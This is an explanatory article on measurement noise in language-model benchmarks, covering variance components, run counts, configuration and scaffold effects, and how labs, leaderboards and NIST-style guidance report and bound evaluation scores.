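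They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. Chance probably explains a good part of this, because with ten seeds per cluster, even five identical clusters would typically show a range of more than 4 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of those based on one small DeepSeek model showed no significant improvement over it, though DeepScaleR did. They used ten sampling seeds but tested only one trained model per method. The results are good evidence about those models but weaker evidence about the training methods, which might have done better or worse with other training seeds.

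Larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but the variation is still large enough to matter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on which run they picked, a model's score in a given scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% level, each system needs about

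$$n_r=2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_R}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma_R=1.5$, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain, the same numbers that *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites from a power analysis of this kind of data.

Potamitis and colleagues ran each of their systems 30 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best model outscored the runner-up in 88% of paired runs. The best reasoning strategy beat the next one in only 77%, so a single run of each would rank the two strategies wrongly almost a quarter of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each strategy would rank them correctly about 95% of the time.

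### Standard errors with repeated answers

These calculations treat the items as fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how a model does on similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, also has to allow for the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this. Let $x_i$ be the average score a model would get on item $i$ over endlessly many answers, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single answer around it. With $n$ items and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the model's overall score is

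$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

To estimate the variance of the mean score, the evaluator averages the scores of the $K$ answers to each of the $n$ items, then divides the variance of these $n$ averages by $n$. Treating all $nK$ answers as independent would make the standard error too small.

Sampling more answers per item reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]=1/6$. Compared with one answer per item, two reduce the total variance by a third and four by half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are sampled.

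In the same example with true/false questions, lowering the temperature to zero would remove the second term without repeated runs, but it would also raise $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. A single answer would be as noisy as before, and repeating it would no longer reduce the noise.

For two models on the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their item scores, the standard error of the difference is

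$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

For two scores of about 77% on GPQA Diamond, a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.2 points to 3.0, and the smallest significant gap from 8.3 points to 5.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing helps most when a model's answers vary more than the items do. In that case, it can reveal differences several times smaller.

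The standard error also needs correcting when test questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. For one of Anthropic's models, correcting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

### The variance of a difference between two models

Miller's formulas cover items and runs but hold the configuration fixed. Generalizability theory can include the configuration as well. The model is what the evaluator wants to measure, and configurations, items and runs are the conditions under which the measurement takes place. In a crossed design, where every model answers every item in every configuration, each mark splits into

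$$Y=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_c+\delta_i+\gamma_{mc}+\eta_{mi}+\kappa_{ci}+\lambda_{mci}+\varepsilon_{mcir}.$$

The first three terms are the effects of the model, the configuration and the item. The next four are interactions. For example, $\eta_{mi}$ is positive if model $m$ does better on item $i$ than its overall score would suggest. The last term is the variation between runs.

Now average over $n_c$ configurations, $n_i$ items and $n_r$ runs, and subtract model B's average from model A's. Everything without an $m$ in its subscript is the same for both models and cancels, which leaves

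$$\hat D=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(\bar\gamma_A-\bar\gamma_B)+(\bar\eta_A-\bar\eta_B)+(\bar\lambda_A-\bar\lambda_B)+(\bar\varepsilon_A-\bar\varepsilon_B).$$

The first bracket is the true difference, and the others are errors. Each bar is an average of independent draws, so its variance is the variance component divided by the number of draws. Subtracting two independent averages doubles it:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D)=2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\gamma}^2}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma_{\eta}^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma_{\lambda}^2}{n_c n_i}+\frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{n_c n_i n_r}\right).$$

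Psychometricians call this type of error relative because it contains only the components that can change a ranking, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains. Checking whether a single model passes a fixed threshold requires adding back the components that cancel when models are compared.

The first term doesn't depend on the number of items. If the model-by-configuration standard deviation $\sigma_\gamma$ is 3 points, testing one configuration leaves a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2\times9}$, or 4.2 points, even with a million items. Testing nine configurations lowers this minimum to 1.4 points. A $\sigma_\gamma$ of 3 points is plausible, since the gaps between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds imply a value of about 1.7.

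Suppose the other standard deviations are $\sigma_\eta=20$, $\sigma_\lambda=10$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon=30$ points, and the evaluator can afford 2,000 answers per model:

| Configurations | Items | Runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 285 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 3.1 |

Spending everything on repeated runs is the worst of these choices, and the best is a moderate number of both configurations and items.

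All of this assumes that the configurations are a sample from a larger population. If they are instead a fixed list, the estimand is the average difference over exactly those configurations,

$$(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+\frac1{n_c}\sum_c(\gamma_{Ac}-\gamma_{Bc}).$$

The interaction is now part of the quantity to estimate, so its term drops out of the error variance. With the same data from seven configurations and 285 items, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 2.0, but the evaluator can no longer draw conclusions about an eighth configuration. In the intermediate case, where $n_c$ configurations are drawn at random from a list of $N$, the interaction's variance term is multiplied by $1-n_c/N$. Sampling nine configurations out of twelve would lower the floor on the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.7.

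### Total Evaluation Error

Messing applies generalizability theory to language models under the name Total Evaluation Error. The method estimates variance components from a crossed experiment, then uses them to project the standard error of other designs.

One experiment used AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models judged 141 responses from four tested models, using five wordings of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight runs. The MMLU experiment gave 200 questions to three models, with five prompts, three temperatures and eight runs. A third experiment had judges rate political texts from 1 to 5. Messing compared the usual 95% intervals, which reflect only the variation between items, with intervals that include the other components:

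| Experiment | Largest component | Usual standard error too small by | Coverage, usual | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Item × judge, 43.9% | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| MMLU | Items, 43.4% | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Political texts | Items, 72.4% | 41% | 49% | 93% |

On AILuminate, the judges agreed on most responses but disagreed about a few borderline ones, so adding judges was worthwhile. The wording of their instructions hardly mattered. Three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. The full design cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only another 3%.

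*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) objects that Messing measures the wrong thing for a benchmark. The AILuminate analysis takes the single response as the object of measurement, so its results show how reliably judges label responses, not how reliably the benchmark ranks models. The objection is fair, because a ranking depends on whether particular judges favor particular models, and even large disagreements between judges about single responses can average out over many items.

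The MMLU results look contradictory, because prompts account for only 0.5% of the variance, yet the usual standard error is 57% too small. The percentages describe a single answer, while the standard error describes an average of 200 items, and averaging shrinks the components by very different amounts:

| Component | Variance of one answer | Share | Divided by | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
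| Items and their interactions | 0.112 | 78% | 200 | 0.00056 |
| Variation between runs | 0.028 | 20% | 1,600 | 0.00002 |
| Prompt and prompt × model | 0.0029 | 2% | 1 | 0.0029 |

All 200 answers share one prompt, so averaging them doesn't reduce the prompt's effect. The last row's share of the variance rises from 2% to more than 80%. The square root of the total variance is 5.9 points. Without the last row it is 2.4 points, or 59% less, which is close to Messing's figure. Adding another 200 items would lower the 5.9 points only to 5.6, while adding a second prompt, which also requires 200 more answers, would lower it to 4.5.

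Only one of the two prompt components, prompt × model, affects a comparison between models that share a prompt. Its standard deviation is about 4.6 points, so a comparison with one prompt would have an error of at least 6.6 points.

That estimate may depend on very little data. Messing tested 45 combinations of prompt, model and temperature on MMLU. The usual interval covered the target in 93% of them, or 42, even though it was less than half as wide as the corrected one. The wider interval also missed three, presumably the same ones, so 42 combinations were close to the target, three were very far away, and none were in between. One prompt that worked badly with one model at all three temperatures would produce this pattern, and Messing notes that prompts had little effect on two of the three models. If so, the component describes one bad pairing of prompt and model, and most other pairs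 of models would have a much lower floor.

In Messing's simulation of worsening coverage, the usual interval's coverage falls from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because the interval narrows around a score that the choice of prompt, judge and temperature has shifted. Messing enlarged some of these effects beyond their measured size to make the drop easy to see. Coverage does fall as items are added, but it may fall less on real benchmarks.

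The AILuminate experiment's 50,760 calls cost only about $12 because each judgment was just a number or a letter. Claude Opus 5 cost $20 per task as an agent in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 4, and at that price 50,760 runs would cost about $1 million.

### Three small models in 612 cells

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured the interaction on safety-related benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in up to 48 configurations, which combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. The full grid has 612 cells. For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which the model that usually trailed came out ahead. This is the highest share for any pair:

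| Benchmark | Configurations | Reversed | Orders of the three models observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, an evaluator could therefore produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration.

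The shares overstate how often a clear lead reverses. A lead of one item, or about 0.3 points, counts as a win, and the table gives only the least stable pair for each benchmark. The two scoring methods also measure different things, since one uses the model's written answer and the other uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The share for TruthfulQA falls to 36.1% with written answers alone and to zero with probabilities alone.

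Interactions between models and settings accounted for 41–54% of the variance in scores based on written answers, which is good evidence of a large interaction for these three models on these tests. But Li, Fan and Zhuang chose the configurations by hand from common practice, so 47.9% isn't the probability that a typical evaluator would get the opposite result. The study also doesn't include any large or closed models.

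### Mixed models

The variance formula needs estimates of its components, and real data often have gaps, because some runs fail and some scaffolds don't support every model. Mixed models, which Keller and colleagues recommend in AI 800-3, can handle both problems. A version with configurations is

$$\log\frac{p_{mci}}{1-p_{mci}}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{mc}+\eta_{mi},$$

where $p_{mci}$ is the probability of a correct answer. The models' effects $\alpha_m$ are fixed, because the evaluator wants to compare these particular models. The other effects are random draws from normal distributions, whose variances the software estimates. To treat the configurations as a fixed list, the evaluator makes $\beta_c$ and $\gamma_{mc}$ fixed effects as well.

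NIST found that its mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The mixed models also show differences that an average doesn't show. For example, language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. They tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time, while their answers to the same fallacy question varied more.

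NIST separates variation between questions from variation within them but includes no component for configurations, so its intervals leave out the floor from the model-by-configuration term. To include it, an evaluator has to add $\beta_c$ and $\gamma_{mc}$, as in the formula above, and run several configurations to estimate them. With only three prompts, Messing's 95% intervals covered the true value 80–90% of the time, though simulating new data from the fitted model corrected the coverage.

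Variance shares from a logistic model aren't comparable with shares from a model of the raw scores. On AILuminate, where 94% of responses were safe, switching to a logistic model raised the item-by-judge share of variance from 44% to 87%.

### How many items, configurations and runs to buy

An evaluator should begin by deciding whether the items and configurations are fixed lists or samples, because this determines which errors remain:

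| Items | Configurations | Errors that remain | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Runs | Runs |
| Sampled | Fixed | Items and runs | Items, then runs |
| Fixed | Sampled | Configurations and runs | Configurations |
| Sampled | Sampled | All | Configurations and items |

Evaluators next need to decide the smallest difference that would matter, such as the gain that would justify switching models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the standard error must be at most the difference divided by 2.8. For a 5-point difference, that is at most about 1.8 points.

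A pilot then supplies the variance components. To find the largest one, Messing suggests 30 items, two prompts and three runs, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. That is too small for comparing models. With the standard deviations used above, 30 items and three runs leave 3.7 points of noise in each model's score in each configuration, more than the 3-point interaction the pilot is meant to measure. One run on 200 items leaves 2.2 points. Two models in five configurations give only four degrees of freedom for estimating the interaction, so its true standard deviation could easily be twice the estimate. It is safer to pilot eight or ten configurations and plan with a value somewhat above the estimate.

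To divide a fixed number of answers, note that the last two terms of the variance formula depend only on the total $n_c n_i$ when there is one run per combination. The first two terms are smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$\frac{n_i}{n_c}=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\gamma^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 20 and 3 points, the evaluator needs about 44 items per configuration. To detect a 5-point difference, 13 configurations with 550 items each are enough, or 7,150 answers per model. If the evaluator cares only about three particular configurations, 460 items each are enough, or 1,380 answers per model.

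Repeated runs are worthwhile once the evaluator has used every available item and configuration, or when adding a configuration takes much more work than another run, as with a scaffold that takes days to set up. They can't compensate for a small benchmark. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and the same standard deviations, the item term alone gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the evaluator can't reliably detect a 5-point difference in generalized accuracy, however many prompts and runs they add. The evaluator can find more questions, settle for detecting differences of about 6 points, or limit the claim to those 198 questions.

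## How evaluation reports and leaderboards handle configurations

Publishers seldom state a score's scope as narrowly as "on these 198 questions, in this setup". Readers usually have to infer the estimand from a note on settings, and some publishers disclose more than others.

### Scores from laboratories

Developers publish a technical report, often called a system card, with each major model. Most scores in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at maximum reasoning effort and default sampling settings (Digital Applied, 2026). The estimand is therefore Fable's expected score at one effort level, in a configuration that Anthropic chose. Averaging over five trials removes much of the random variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they do for some agents on SWE-bench Verified, the average of five has a standard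 deviation of about 0.7.

Many customers use a lower effort level, though. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* quotes advice that users default to high effort and save the next level, xhigh, for their hardest problems. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now recommends a smaller model, Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks. A customer who follows such advice gets a different configuration from the one behind the headline score. On the coding test FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max.

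GPT-5.5 scored between 5% and 6% on that test at every effort level, so Fable led whichever levels are compared. Anthropic similarly claimed in the card that Fable at medium effort beat every other model at any effort level. This kind of claim is more useful than a single pair of scores because it holds whichever effort level the rivals' customers choose.

According to Digital Applied, Anthropic copied its rivals' scores from their own cards and didn't rerun the models. The result is an own-configuration comparison, in which each developer chose the scaffold, effort level and number of trials for its own model. If a rival reported the best of many attempts, the copied score includes that selection bias. Developers' own scores can also be well above an outside evaluator's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list xAI's Grok 4 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with an independent scaffold and at 72–75% with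 xAI's.

When a company reruns its competitors' models, the conditions are equal, but the company has little reason to search hard for a competitor's best prompt. Anthropic took this approach for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported that Fable outperformed other frontier models in the same scaffold and most AI systems built specifically for robots. The first result compares models in a shared scaffold, while the second compares whole systems.

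On ARC-AGI-3, both GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% come from setups adapted to OpenAI's models.

### When a different model answers

Safeguards are also part of a configuration. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

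These safeguards caused trouble for outside evaluators of Fable 5, because flagged prompts never reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in Anthropic's own apps, including the coding scaffold Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered these prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. Most evaluators used the programming interface, which returned a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or turn on a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8.

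With the fallback on, the score measures the product a customer uses. Turning it off removes the second model's help, so the score then measures only Fable and its safeguards. Neither score measures what the underlying model could do if the safeguards let the prompt through, because testing that would require access to Mythos.

How an evaluation treats fallback answers can affect a close ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested Fable 5.1 with the fallback on and gave it 66 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it first, ahead of Opus 5 with 63. Fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. If they also handled 4% of the tasks, counting those tasks as failures could have lowered Fable's score by up to 4 points and moved it out of first place. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because flagged tasks may need unusually few tokens and probably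 cluster in a few of the index's benchmarks. Opus 5 was one of the two fallback models, so its answers may have earned some of Fable's points.

Developers also apply results from one configuration to another. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5 withstands malicious attacks on agents and applies the finding to Fable 5 "by extension". This is reasonable if the safeguards don't make the model more vulnerable to such attacks, but testing Fable 5 as well would have shown whether they do.

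### Independent evaluators and leaderboards

Some evaluators publish a judgment instead of a score. The research group METR examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on one test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. It was judging roughly what the model can do at its best, which no single benchmark measures. METR discloses that it was unpaid, that it accessed the model through the API, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. It dates its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that it may differ from the version on sale.

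Artificial Analysis includes the effort level in each entry's name. It lists *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* as "Max, Default Fallback", which identifies the effort level and the rule for flagged prompts. The entry has 65 points, the highest of 74 models, but is the most expensive of 73 at $26.54 per task. It produced 275 million output tokens, compared with a median of 72.8 million. In its September ranking, Artificial Analysis scored four of the top five models at max effort and the other, Grok 4.6, at high. This is close to comparing each model at its maximum, although the labels don't guarantee similar budgets.

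The firm's two pages also show why a score needs a version number for the test. Fable 5.2 ranked first in November with 65 points, although Fable 5.1 had 66 in September, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the index, retested the older model or left it out of the ranking. Without a version number, a reader who compares the two scores could conclude that the newer model is slightly worse.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the provider, temperature, top_p, top_k, output limit and effort level, but gives three of these settings only as "Default". A reader who wants to repeat the test in a year will need the actual values, because a provider can change its defaults. Most scores have an error margin, but one score is listed as 63.33% ± 0.00. That margin almost certainly leaves out variation from the choice of items, since a model that gets some items right and others wrong would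 score differently on a new set.

Leaderboards can also omit evaluation dates. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes an Artificial Analysis leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. Fable's 95% interval (1,246 to 1,297) lies entirely above the runner-up's (1,176 to 1,232), so their order is fairly secure. However, the leaderboard doesn't show when Fable was evaluated, and a developer may update a model without changing its name.

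Zhang, Xu and colleagues complain that leaderboards such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench credit an agent's score to the model alone. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoids this by testing models in several scaffolds, so each result belongs to a specific pair of model and scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a minimal shared scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models on coding tasks, but acknowledges that any such scaffold will suit some models better than others.

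| Publisher and result | What receives the score | Estimand it implies | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card | Model | Own configuration, max effort | Effort, sampling, five trials, copied rival scores |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo | Model | Shared scaffold | Rival frontier models used the same scaffold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | Model in OpenAI's scaffold | Own configuration | The two settings that OpenAI changed |
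| METR, Mythos 5.2 | Early snapshot | Judgment of best ability | Access, evidence used, Anthropic's role |
| AI Security Institute, hacking tests | Model at a token budget | Success rate at each budget | Budgets and cost per run |
| Epoch AI, advice on coding tests | Model | Shared scaffold | Scaffold and its possible bias |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Model, scaffold and effort level | Shared and own scaffold | Score for each combination |
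| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Model and scaffold | Result for each pair | Scaffold, effort, tokens and cost |
| Artificial Analysis | Model at one effort level | One configuration per entry | Effort, fallback, tokens, cost and time |
| Vals AI | Model | One configuration, max effort | Provider, decoding, output limit, effort, margins |

Two scores from different rows of this table are hardly ever comparable, even if the model and the benchmark are the same.

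### What published margins of error include

Messing surveyed 13 widely used evaluations to find out which sources of variation their margins of error include. Ten are benchmarks, and three are studies in which language models labeled texts. None of the 13 accounts for the prompt, the temperature and their interactions. The ten benchmarks fall into three groups:

| Published uncertainty | Benchmarks |
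|---|---|
| None | MMLU, Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI |
| Choice of items or votes | AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard |
| Bounds based on the graders' error rates | AILuminate |

AILuminate's bounds appear only in the technical paper, while the public leaderboard shows a grade from Poor to Excellent. Messing's tables are inconsistent about whether the bounds account for the choice of items.

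The uncertainty from a benchmark's limited set of questions can be enough to prevent a ranking. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and its developers later found that only 22.6% of model pairs had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions, the share was 87.4%. Both figures somewhat understate how many pairs can be distinguished, because requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between scores. MT-Bench also identifies its grader only by a general model name, so when the provider points that name to a new snapshot, scores from before and after the change come from different graders.

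The survey supports a weaker criticism than it seems to, because an interval that leaves out prompt variation is not too narrow if MMLU's estimand is accuracy with one particular prompt. The interval is too narrow when someone uses the score to claim that one model is generally better than another. Readers routinely make that claim, and few of these benchmarks discourage it.

Two of the blanks in Messing's table also understate how much the prompts vary. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, keeps the prompt's format fixed but varies the worked examples in it, using three random selections. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts, so the variation between votes includes differences in wording. The site's rating is close to an average over prompts weighted by real use, at least for the kind of people who vote there.

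### Official guidance

The US government's main text on the subject is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, released it on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, an international guide based partly on AI 800-2 still referred readers to the initial draft.

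The draft has four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. External validity is the extent to which results hold under real conditions, and performance optimization is what others call elicitation. These principles often conflict. Using one shared configuration improves comparability, using whatever customers use improves external validity, and searching separately for each model's best configuration improves performance. Cost control limits how many of these an evaluator can do. An evaluator has to choose an estimand before deciding how much weight to give each principle.

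The draft's statistical advice covers variation from the random sampling of answers and from the choice of items. For configurations, it offers only a caution that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". An evaluator could therefore follow the advice and still publish an interval that is far too narrow for a claim about other prompts.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that CAISI should make reliability a fifth principle. Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability combines consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording and environment, and how well an agent can predict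 its own failures. They recommend running every task several times (they used five), varying prompts, data formats and infrastructure faults, and publishing how much results vary on each task.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, as the pass^k measure shows. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can find those tasks and give them to someone else.

Consistency and accuracy measure different things, so reports should give consistency alongside accuracy. Consistency also costs more to measure. At the price of Claude Opus 5's most expensive runs on Terminal-Bench 4, five passes would cost about $6,400, and varying the prompts would add to that. The Princeton University researchers also found that faulty answer keys distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. For example, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks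 overconfident if the key is wrong.

In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes comparability in how outputs are graded from comparability in how models generate them. The guide says evaluators should always use the same grading criteria and graders, but how models generate outputs can differ depending on the goal. If evaluators want to know whether a prompt suits one model better than another, they should keep prompts and settings constant. If they want to estimate the best score each model can reach, they should look for conditions in which it performs well.

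This is the clearest official statement that the question an evaluation is meant to answer should determine the configuration. Identical grading can favor some models, so evaluators also need to check that the grader accepts correct answers from every model.

The Network advises evaluators to justify their temperature, report the effort level with the score, name the provider, and state whether safeguards were on. They should also choose a summary that fits the purpose, such as the mean for typical use or a worst case for risk assessment, and explain how they combined several attempts at one item. For each run, they should keep the full logs, the model version, and the exact code version. The Network considers it best practice to agree on the research plan before testing starts.

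To detect a faulty serving provider, the Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This check can catch real errors, but evaluators who adjust their setup until the scores match will end up measuring the developer's configuration.

The guide covers automated tests of models, but not how to interpret the results. It leaves agent evaluations, including scaffold design, mostly to other documents, so it gives evaluators little help with the evaluations where configuration often matters most.

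In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the Network. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluation set out to measure and not a flaw in the setup. Reproducibility requires developers to record their configurations in detail. Which configurations they should run depends mainly on external validity, meaning that the result holds under real conditions. A test of misuse should therefore reflect what a capable attacker would do, so a score from a plain prompt with default settings would be hard to defend. The three requirements don't cover how a developer should compare its model with a rival's.

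### The Harness Card

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the scaffold in seven layers. They filled one in for the full scaffold in their experiment with three models and three scaffolds:

| Layer | What it covers | Entry for the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
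| Tool | Tools, their descriptions and error messages | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries and delegation | Three attempts, return to any of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
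| Verification | Output checks, self-checks and tests | Self-checks, full validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Mainly a list of permitted actions |

The complete card lists 43 items to report. Most are easy to provide, and several would have explained puzzling results in other studies. For example, the time limit on commands determined whether Kimi K3 could recover from a stalled script.

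The card has no field for reasoning effort, temperature, the model snapshot or the number of runs, so two evaluators could submit identical cards and get very different scores. It also lacks one for how the evaluators chose the scaffold, which readers need to judge selection bias. Messing's shorter reporting list, which includes the exact prompt, model version, temperature and number of runs, fills some of these gaps.

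Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect the card to help readers attribute a difference in scores to the model, the scaffold or their interaction. Readers would also need at least the two-by-two grid that they recommend, because a card doesn't show how many points a scaffold adds. The card is mainly useful for identifying comparisons that readers shouldn't make.

### Disclosure or a standard scaffold

Requiring every entrant to use the same scaffold lets readers compare the models, at least in that scaffold. It also stops a developer from trying twenty scaffolds and submitting the best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who prefer disclosure to uniformity, concede that disclosure may not prevent this kind of selection.

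Opponents of a universal scaffold argue that its design would favor some models and hide the often large gains from better scaffolds. A scaffold designed around the weaknesses of this year's models may also hinder next year's, and changing it makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. Developers could also train their models to do well in the official scaffold without improving them in the ones customers use.

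Commercial interests work against both policies. Companies that sell coding agents compete on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. A standard scaffold keeps any advantage from that software out of the score, and full disclosure shows competitors how the software works. Full disclosure can also be unwieldy. Mowshowitz links to a 950,000-character text that an outsider presented as Fable 5.2's system prompt. A prompt that long can't be printed in a footnote, but an evaluator could archive it and cite the exact version.

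Disclosure takes the entrant some staff time and almost no computing, but a standard scaffold requires someone to rerun every model. Running one expensive model on a hard agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so a leaderboard with dozens of entries needs a sponsor or has to charge the developers it ranks.

Disclosing the configuration is the better minimum requirement, because a score has no clear meaning without it and most developers can describe their setup with little effort. A leaderboard that ranks models also needs at least one shared scaffold, and it can list developers' own scaffolds separately as products. A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret could let an independent evaluator run other companies' models in it and publish only the scores. Readers would then learn whether the scaffold helps every model or only the developer's own.

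### A statement that fixes the estimand

An evaluator can describe a comparison completely in a few sentences. This example uses invented models and results:

> We ran model A (snapshot of November 3, 2026) and model B (snapshot of October 12, 2026) on 250 coding tasks, three times in each of the same four scaffolds, at high effort and default temperature, with at most 5 million tokens per task. We estimate how much more often A solves a task of this kind in one attempt than B does, averaged equally over the four scaffolds. We chose the scaffolds, weights and limits before any scored run. We counted refusals and timeouts as failures and reran tasks that ended in a provider error. A solved 61.2% and B 57.0%, a difference of 4.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 8.1). A's lead in the four scaffolds was 9.1, 6.0, 3.2 and −1.5 points. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and variation between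 runs, but not for other scaffolds. We did not search for either model's best configuration.

The four separate leads show readers who use only the last scaffold that B did slightly better there. They also show why the evaluators limit their claim to these scaffolds. The leads have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so if the evaluators treated the scaffolds as a random sample, the interval around the average lead of 4.2 points would extend about 7 points either way and include zero. The evaluators could use the headline "A leads B by 4 points on average across four scaffolds at high effort", but not "A beats B".
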